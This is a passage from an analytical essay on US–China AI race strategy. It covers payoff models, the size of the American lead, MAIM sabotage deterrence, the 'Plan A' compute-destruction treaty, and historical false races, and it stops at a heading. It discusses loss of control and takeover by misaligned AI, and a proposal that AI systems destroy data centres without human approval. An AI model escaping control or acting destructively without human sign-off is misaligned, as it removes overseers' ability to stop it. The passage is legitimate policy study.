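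Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control or dominate the United States. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut the 20% risk to below 10% would reverse the decision.

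They think such an agreement could survive imperfect inspection. In their stag hunt, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. The threshold is low because they assume mutual restraint is worth so much.

Their optimism about inspection is the weakest part of the argument. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, though they concede that spreading training over many sites would make this harder. The companies closest to superintelligence in 2026 also sell their models to the public, and Anthropic says China's military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. An inspector would therefore have to distinguish a forbidden project from the next version of an ordinary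 product.

### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning the race would give a country a decisive advantage. AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so being first would not be enough without a large lead. Such a lead is hard to build and keep because followers can copy what leaders discover, spies can steal finished models, and a desperate rival can turn to sabotage.

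Military strength also depends on things other than software. Bauschard points out that AI-guided drones still need minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and supply lines. China might use AI in more factories while the United States has the better model, so it isn't clear what "leading in AI" means. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would soon automate factories too. The objection is therefore strongest for the first few years, before a leader could build robots in huge numbers.

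These doubts also weaken Katzke and Futerman's warning about war, because China has little reason to risk nuclear war over a project that wouldn't let the United States dominate it. A critic therefore can't treat the doubts and the warning as independent objections. But China might still attack if it wrongly expected US domination, and AI could escape human control without giving any country a decisive lead.

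Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing also underestimate its risks. They list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first. Nuclear war could become more likely even without superintelligence, because a country may be more willing to launch its warheads if it thinks AI has revealed where they are hidden.

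They turn these arguments into payoffs by revising the prisoner's dilemma in the first section. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because domination is doubtful. Holding back is then worse than racing unless the rival is certain to hold back too, in which case the two are equally good. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which turns the game into a stag hunt. In this game, a country should hold back if its rival is at least one third likely to do so.

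The conclusion thus depends heavily on the value of cooperation, which they don't estimate. They say only the order of the payoffs matters, but this last step changes the order. They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because they doubt that China is racing now.

### Can a lead buy safety?

Rendall and his co-authors point out that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety would require the United States to win the race, reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want to use its lead this way. They note that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment.

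Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test that shows a model is dangerous achieves little if the developer will continue anyway. Speed also reduces what researchers can learn, because if AI advances twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and China in 42, so the United States could spend six months on safety before China reached that level. The table shows how hurrying changes the time available for safety.

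| What happens | US arrives | China arrives | Time the US can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes pace | 36 months | 42 months | 6 months |
| The US hurries and China's date stays the same | 24 months | 42 months | 18 months |
| The US hurries and China speeds up too | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Chip controls delay China | 36 months | 54 months | 18 months |

In the second row, hurrying gives American researchers more time with dangerous models before China's arrival, though it doesn't delay that arrival. The extra time would be valuable if Amodei is right that recent models are a "gold mine" for safety research. In the third row, theft, copying or alarm makes China arrive sooner, so the United States gains nothing and the world loses a year.

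The policy in the last row is closest to Anthropic's, and it lengthens a country's lead without requiring the country to hurry. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish keeping a general technological advantage from racing to superintelligence. But restrictions can provoke a response too. Bauschard warns that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that it was running out of time, and act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still could.

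Rendall and his co-authors recommend sharing safety research even without a treaty, since no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, whereas better control of AI may encourage a state to deploy a more capable system, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in their model. Rendall and his co-authors' paper is weakest as advice to a government already convinced that China is racing, because it doesn't compare the harm of Chinese domination with the risk of losing control. Such a government could accept all three dangers and still decide to race.

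### What would make racing worthwhile?

The three papers agree that racing makes losing control of AI more likely, that a country's conduct affects whether its rival races, and that both countries would be better off cooperating. Aschenbrenner agrees with them that a close race is especially dangerous. They disagree about quantities, and a simple calculation shows which of them matter.

Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −1. Racing raises a country's chance of winning, if doom is avoided, from 50% to 80%, but it also raises P(doom) from 10% to 20%. The table gives the expected value when doom is worth −9 and when it is worth −3.

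| Choice | Doom nine times as bad | Doom three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Race | −1.32 | −0.12 |

In the first column, for example, racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.2 × 9, or −1.32. The country should hold back in the first case and race in the second. The two choices have equal value when doom is 4.8 times as bad as winning is good. When doom is nine times as bad, even a guaranteed victory would not justify racing, because racing would still have an expected value of −1.00.

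Two other inputs can reverse the answer at nine times:

- **The danger that racing adds.** Racing is better if it raises P(doom) from 10% to anything below about 15.6%. Aschenbrenner would go further, since he thinks a comfortable lead would make disaster less likely.
- **The harm of losing.** Racing is better if losing is more than about 2.4 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as doom, racing is worth −2.60 and holding back −4.50.

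The second point matters most to longtermists who fear a permanent dictatorship. Their answer depends on how likely a Chinese victory is to lead to one, and how much of the future's value would survive under it.

If the rival also races, the chance of winning returns to 50% while P(doom) stays at 20%. Each side then expects −1.80 if doom is nine times as bad, or −0.60 if it is three times as bad. Both would do better if neither raced, but a country that holds back while its rival races has a 20% chance of winning and expects even less, −2.28 or −1.08. The game is a stag hunt if doom is nine times as bad and a prisoner's dilemma if it is three times as bad.

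### How large is the American lead?

Amodei argues that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so the size of that lead matters even to people who want to slow down. Volz and Metz (2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*) reported in September that Western experts generally put the best American models around six months ahead. Two estimates from November suggest that the lead may grow. Parekh (2026, *AI*) put it at three to six months, rising to nine as the United States restricts access to chips, rented computing power and model outputs. Ahmed (2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) also put it at up to nine months.

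*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. This is consistent with the other estimates, because a model can score almost as well as a competing model and still be released months later.

The gap in computing power is much wider. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that, by the research group Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 25 times less computing power than the American company Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What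 Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has roughly 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

These ratios can be converted into years of growth. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about 1.6 years, and a 25-fold gap about 2.7 years. China could take longer to grow that much if export controls keep its growth below the world's.

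Anthropic says the lead in models is so much shorter because Chinese companies have talented researchers, but also because they smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad and distil American models. It thinks that stopping the last three could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. If it is right about distillation, Chinese companies would also have less to copy whenever American companies slowed down. The United States might then be able to slow down by somewhat more than its present lead, though nobody knows by how much.

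Aschenbrenner imagines a six-month delay for safety in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would use up a six-month lead. Amodei hopes that his plan for pacing AI development would gain "an extra year or two", but most of that would have to come from agreement with China or from holding China back. Ordinary safety rules would use up much less of a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. On these figures, competition with China is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one to safety rules.

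## Can threats of sabotage keep rivals from racing?

A government afraid to pause alone could try to stop its rival by threatening to wreck the rival's project. If the threat worked, each country could hold back without relying on the other's goodwill. The best-known proposal of this kind borrows from nuclear deterrence.

### How nuclear deterrence works

A first strike is an attempt to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that enough would survive to devastate an attacker. As a result, neither side could gain by striking first, and neither had to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

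The threat must also be credible, meaning that the enemy believes the country making it is able and willing to carry it out. Retaliation can't save cities that have already been destroyed, so the enemy will always have some doubt that the country would retaliate. But even a small chance of national destruction can be enough to deter an attack.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. The red line (the act that triggers a response) is obvious. The victim can see an attack coming and knows who launched it. Its weapons will probably survive, and its retaliation will almost certainly succeed. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this.

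### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an equivalent for AI in the paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states respond to any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage.

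The three argue that other states would fear both domination by a successful project and a loss of control over the AI, so they would have a motive to stop the project whether or not they expected it to go well. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, asks readers to imagine that Beijing is in the lead and close to AI that improves itself, and to consider what Washington might do.

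The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human help. The response would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical strikes on data centres. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next.

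Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the AI superpowers are already in a MAIM standoff, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. They want states to make the standoff safer by explaining their red lines, allowing inspections and keeping data centres away from cities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

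The claim that the standoff already exists is only partly right. States can spy on and damage each other's AI projects, but deterrence also requires a threat that the other side has heard and believes. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reports that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest.

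### When would the threat work?

Suppose a state gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *C* if a rival stops it, both compared with never starting. Let *k* be the chance that the rival detects the project and stops it. The state then expects (1 − *k*)*G* − *kC* from going ahead, and this is negative when

*k* > *G*/(*G* + *C*).

If *C* is a quarter of *G*, *k* must exceed 80% for the threat to work. A rival with a 70% chance of detecting the project in time and an 80% chance of then stopping it has a *k* of only 56%. The project would still be worth 0.3*G* on average, so the threat would fail.

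| Loss if a rival stops the project | Chance of stopping it needed to deter |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the gain from success | 91% |
| One quarter | 80% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| Three times the gain | 25% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% |

Nuclear retaliation belongs near the bottom of this table, which is why MAD can deter even when retaliation is quite doubtful. Victims of sabotage lose mainly money and time, so it belongs near the top. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a similar argument, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it risks little by continuing.

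A threatener could raise *C* by promising to attack targets other than the project. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which only makes the forbidden act likely to fail. MIRI warns that MAIM would probably have to include punishment to work, and that punishment carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

The value of *G* depends partly on what the state expects if it holds back. Suppose winning is worth 1 and sabotage leaves its victim 0.25 worse off. If the rival is also holding back, the threshold is 80%. If the state believes that restraint means certain defeat, worth −1, winning would improve its position by 2 and the threshold rises to 89%. Threats therefore work better when both sides face them and neither expects to lose by stopping.

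A state that fears AI is easier to deter. If the rival is holding back, P(doom) is 5%, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then finishing the project is worth only 0.5, and the threshold falls to 67%. If P(doom) is above 10%, the state wouldn't want to build even without a threat, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Sabotage threats are therefore aimed mainly at governments that think the danger is small.

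A LessWrong post, *The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium. This is too strong. If *k* is above the threshold for both states, neither gains by starting a project, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. It is harder to tell whether *k* could ever be that high.

### Could a rival see the project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a country could misjudge a rival's progress in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, which could start a needless conflict. Or American spies might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead, in which case the United States would not act on its threat of sabotage.

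Better algorithms are harder to track than chips and data centres, which are fairly easy to count. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model far more cheaply than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 surprised them. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American laboratories work at the frontier, some of them across several sites. Chinese companies often publish their models, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. Spying can also make things worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal it.

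Deterrence depends as much on how long a rival has to respond as on what it can see. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might be over before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it lasting months to years. Nobody has observed one, so a government would have to plan for both possibilities.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state needs the threat to get inspectors in but can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility is a feature of any race to superintelligence, not of MAIM in particular. They are right that MAIM doesn't cause the problem, but *k* is still low.

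### Where is the red line?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, the launch of a missile, but AI research becomes automated gradually. A state could move towards a recursion (AI systems improving AI) in many small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this tactic salami slicing.

Forbidding only the dangerous part is also hard. MIRI notes that a model built to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too, and that developers often can't predict how capable a model will be. A model's abilities may also grow after its main training ends. A red line against automated research might in practice have to cover most progress at the frontier.

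Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with a vague line and clarify it through continuing talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, provide one channel for such talks, having held 14 rounds of unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and security since October 2019.

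The comparison with cyberattacks supports MAIM less than its proponents suggest. Everyone would notice if a national power grid went down, so the victim could decide afterwards whether the attack was bad enough to respond to. Under MAIM, the state making the threat has to decide before any harm is done, using evidence that the other side will dispute.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments could monitor either more easily and would have more time to respond, but states would give up some of the other benefits of advanced AI. His version of deterrence would prevent advanced AI development instead of policing its last stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would do much the same by treaty, potentially for decades.

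### Would sabotage stop the project?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers can go back to earlier versions of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the strategy exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which cyberwarfare, or even physical strikes, halted AI development, though he says the sample was small.

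Mazarr and his RAND colleagues are even more doubtful about physical attack. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, argue that AI projects are vulnerable because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

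A delay could still be useful to the state that causes it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. But the rival could eventually succeed. If it restarts after every interruption, and each attempt has an independent 56% chance of failing, it has an 82% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

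A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's model could count as maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft might well preserve the balance of power, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of the AI, since two governments would then have the dangerous system.

### Would a nuclear power carry out the threat?

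A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore rather risk American domination than risk nuclear war by attacking American data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet programme that ended its monopoly. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in power.

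A state's decision to strike would depend on how close its rival's project seemed to success. Suppose the state thinks domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, and that a strike would have an 80% chance of stopping the project. If the project is otherwise 60% likely to succeed, the strike is worthwhile as long as the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 24%. If the project is only 10% likely to succeed, the limit is 4%. The threat therefore becomes more believable as the project nears success, but the time left to act shrinks and may run out. Mazarr adds that a state which finishes first may be able to prevent the attack.

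These figures assume that the winner could dominate a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because countermeasures could protect a second strike even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, rivals have less reason to attack, which makes the threat behind MAIM harder to believe.

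Today, training an AI model is a normal commercial activity, while bombing a data centre is an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start treating a bid for superintelligence as an act of war too, once they understand what it could do. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD after they had seen what nuclear weapons do, and a comparable demonstration of superintelligence might come too late.

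### Secrecy, dispersal and striking early

A state that takes the threat seriously has good reason to hide, scatter or fortify its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise states to leave their projects vulnerable.

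Protecting data centres weakens deterrence under MAIM, whereas protecting missiles made war less likely under MAD during the Cold War, because a country no longer had to fire them early. Mazarr makes this objection and proposes the opposite policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would improve its intelligence, keep up in AI, and hide, disperse and defend its infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

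The two approaches could work badly together. If the United States fortified its data centres on RAND's advice while Chinese strategists thought like Hendrycks and Khoja, those strategists would take the new defences as confirmation of an American bid for dominance.

Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many steps, so that no country faces sudden defeat. If it arrives quickly, a country may break its promise not to attack as soon as it receives an alarming intelligence report. Resilience also does not slow anyone down, and Frelinger and Mueller say that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI.

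The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so considers attacking first. Mazarr and his colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that superintelligence would create these temptations anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation are safer than improvised ones. Agreed steps could plausibly help when a state knows what its rival is doing and wants to signal displeasure, but they help much less when the state is acting on a false alarm, because the rival has nothing to stop doing.

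*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would extend MAIM to several states and combine it with international control of AI. With more states involved, there would be more false alarms, and the unilateralist's curse would apply to sabotage too, since a single state that wrongly judged a project dangerous could attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

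### Using the threat to support a treaty

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a step towards agreements that states can enforce. The most detailed plan of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in mid-2026. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that none of the default routes to superintelligence is safe.

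Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China would move their chips to licensed data centres open to each other's auditors, so that each could be confident it had accounted for at least 98.5% of the other's chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how each country could threaten to destroy the other's data centres. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would run only while the other country kept sending permission, and a country that broke the deal would lose its chips.

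This "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" avoids several of MAIM's problems. A treaty would define the red line, inspectors would do much of the monitoring now left to spies, and the targets would be few and exposed. But the plan slows software progress while letting computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks in 2033. In 2040 it could take less than a day, so inspectors who needed several days to confirm a breach would be too late.

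Forethought's main concern is whether anyone would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. Destroying the data centres would also weaken China's position relative to the United States. Under the plan, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both had to rely on the chips they kept in storage. To prevent a quick recovery, each side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

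If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a breach and the other side had a 95% chance of being able to respond in time, a 50% chance of choosing to respond would lower *k* to 45%. Under the earlier condition, that is too low to deter even a state that would lose as much from retaliation as it would gain from success.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy with nobody able to stop it. Forethought also suggests freezing the growth of computing power and letting software advance slowly, so that any breakdown of the deal would be less explosive. Either proposal would need more cooperation than existed in 2026. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement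 between the two countries.

### Deterrence between companies

Companies can't lawfully sabotage one another, so MAIM has no direct equivalent among them. They can match a rival's speed, though, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show how this can work as a threat. Two companies may both go slowly because each knows that speeding up would set off a race, which would hasten a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The threat matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, both companies race anyway, and if it is high enough, permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

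Hidden progress weakens this kind of deterrence, since a company can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section every quarter, and each values the next quarter 80% as much as the present one. A company that secretly speeds up gets 4 a quarter instead of 3 until its rival responds, and 2 a quarter from then on. Cheating leaves the company slightly worse off if the rival takes three quarters to respond, but better off if it takes four.

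A threat to match a rival's speed is credible because a company that falls behind wants to speed up anyway. But carrying out the threat increases the danger for everyone, including people outside the race. A MAIM attack would at least remove a dangerous project, if it worked and did not escalate.

Companies can also refuse to supply a rival, for example by cutting off access to models that it might copy. They can sue, as Musk sued OpenAI, but they would have to show a breach of some law or contract, and developing AI quickly isn't one. Regulation comes closest to doing lawfully what MAIM would do by force. A regulator that detected 90% of violations and halted 95% of the projects involved would have a *k* of about 86%, enough to deter a company even if its loss from a halt were only a quarter of its gain from success, and the company couldn't threaten war in reply. But no national regulator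 has that power over a developer in another country.

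## Does believing in a race help to create one?

Sabotage threats and head starts make sense only against a rival that is racing or soon will be. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument common in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine it can't control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson has met many people in the industry who admit they are not experts on China and then defend American strategy on such grounds.

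"China won't" is a version of premise 4, that our restraint would not make the rival hold back. Like premise 1, that somebody will build the technology soon whatever we do, it is a forecast about people who are also trying to predict what we will do. Acting on either forecast can therefore help to make it true.

### How a false belief comes true

Suppose that countries A and B are developing AI at the same moderate pace, and neither plans to go faster.

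1. A expects B to race, so A speeds up.
2. B sees A's new pace but not the fear behind it, and speeds up to avoid falling behind.
3. A takes B's new pace as proof that B was racing all along, and speeds up again.
4. B draws the same conclusion about A.

A's belief that B was racing was false at the first step but true by the third. A now has real evidence for that belief, but A's own conduct produced the evidence.

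Such a race doesn't always last. Suppose countries A and B each spend 10 units on AI for their own reasons, such as profit, plus half of whatever they expect the other to spend. If both predict correctly, each spends 20. Then A wrongly expects B to spend 60 and raises its own spending to 40, so B raises its spending from 20 to 30. If A noticed its mistake, it would cut back to 25, B would follow, and both would gradually return to 20. The false belief does lasting harm only if A can't or won't cut back, perhaps because it has signed contracts or because it takes B's increase as proof that it was right.

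Beliefs matter more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides build whatever they believe, so a false belief can't cause the race. In an earlier example of a stag hunt, with P(doom) at 20%, a side did better to pause if its rival was at least 44% likely to pause. Two governments would therefore both pause if each put this chance at 50%, but both would build if each put it at 40%. In either case they would feel that events had proved them right, although the payoffs were the same.

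A rival that builds out of fear looks much the same from outside as one that builds to dominate. In a security dilemma, each side would stop if it were sure the other would, so good evidence of restraint reassures a frightened rival. A rival that wants to dominate would treat the same restraint as an opportunity. The most useful evidence about a rival's motives therefore comes from times when it was under no pressure and could have seized an advantage.

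Speed can also spread without any fear, because competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI, as an article in Lawfare points out.

### The German bomb

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) warned effective altruists about two earlier races in which the rival was not racing. The first began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. After German scientists split the uranium atom, Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in a letter.

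Belfield overstates the letter by describing it as a call for the Manhattan Project. Einstein and Szilard asked for faster experiments, a supply of uranium and closer contact between physicists and the government, and Roosevelt at first set up only a small committee. He approved a full programme in October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Scientists in Britain also feared a German bomb, and the historian Alex Wellerstein names Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls as the main ones to voice that fear (*When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, 2015).

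Belfield dates Germany's decision against a bomb programme to June 1942. German officials and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that Germany had made the decision by the end of 1942 and that research continued, though never on an industrial scale.

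The Allies didn't know this. Preston (2017), in a history paper at Columbia University, describes how they pieced together fragments of intelligence and mistakenly assumed that Germany was trying to build a bomb. They remained unsure until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew.

Carrying on for the original reason is harder to defend. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, and asked to leave. Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, wrote that Rotblat was the only scientist to resign, and that officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from giving his reasons. A reader of Belfield's essay points out that others at Los Alamos could have reached the same conclusion. But the United States was still at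 war with Japan, and the scientists had spent years working on a weapon that was nearly ready. Szilard stayed, and in July 1945 organised a petition, signed by 70 scientists, against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

Germany never took the second step in the spiral, which would have been to speed up in response to the Allies. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on whether Germany knew what they were doing. Although Germany wasn't racing, the effort to beat it helped to start a race with the Soviet Union, then an ally. Soviet spies copied the American work, Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test followed in August 1949.

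### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could take off.

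Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, working 70-hour weeks on how to deter such an attack. He later joined permanently but didn't sign up for the pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect it. Belfield thinks people in effective altruism and AI safety will recognise the urgency, the sense of mission and the belief in having seen a danger outsiders missed.

In 1961 Ellsberg learned of a new intelligence estimate. By his account, the Soviets had exactly four of the missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate of September 1961, however, gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Both figures are far below the hundreds that analysts had predicted.

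The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had helped create the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His bluff made the Soviet Union look stronger, but it also gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles.

Ellsberg concluded that he had misjudged Soviet aims as well as the Soviet missile force. The years from 1959 to 1962 were Moscow's only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and it hadn't tried. This is good evidence against a crash programme, but weaker evidence of peaceful intentions. The early missiles were liquid-fuelled and stood on unprotected sites, so even an aggressive government might have waited for better ones.

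The United States kept building after it discovered its error. Belfield estimates that without the scare, the build-up of such missiles would have come around five years later, at about the time the Soviets began their own. In October 1961 the American official Roswell Gilpatric revealed in a speech that Washington knew the Soviets had been bluffing. Belfield suggests that this humiliation may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. If so, even correcting a false belief can be dangerous when it exposes a rival's weakness.

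Readers objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that fit the conclusion. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and didn't try to show that mistaken races are more common than mistaken restraint. Belfield worries that people will back a sprint to AGI whenever a rival has more than a 10% chance of getting there first. Even with perfectly accurate forecasts, this policy would start many unnecessary races. If a country sprinted every time the chance was 10%, then in nine cases out of ten the rival would not have won even without the sprint. The policy may still be wise if losing is terrible enough, but it is much harder to justify when the sprint itself could cause a catastrophe.

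### Race talk and AI policy

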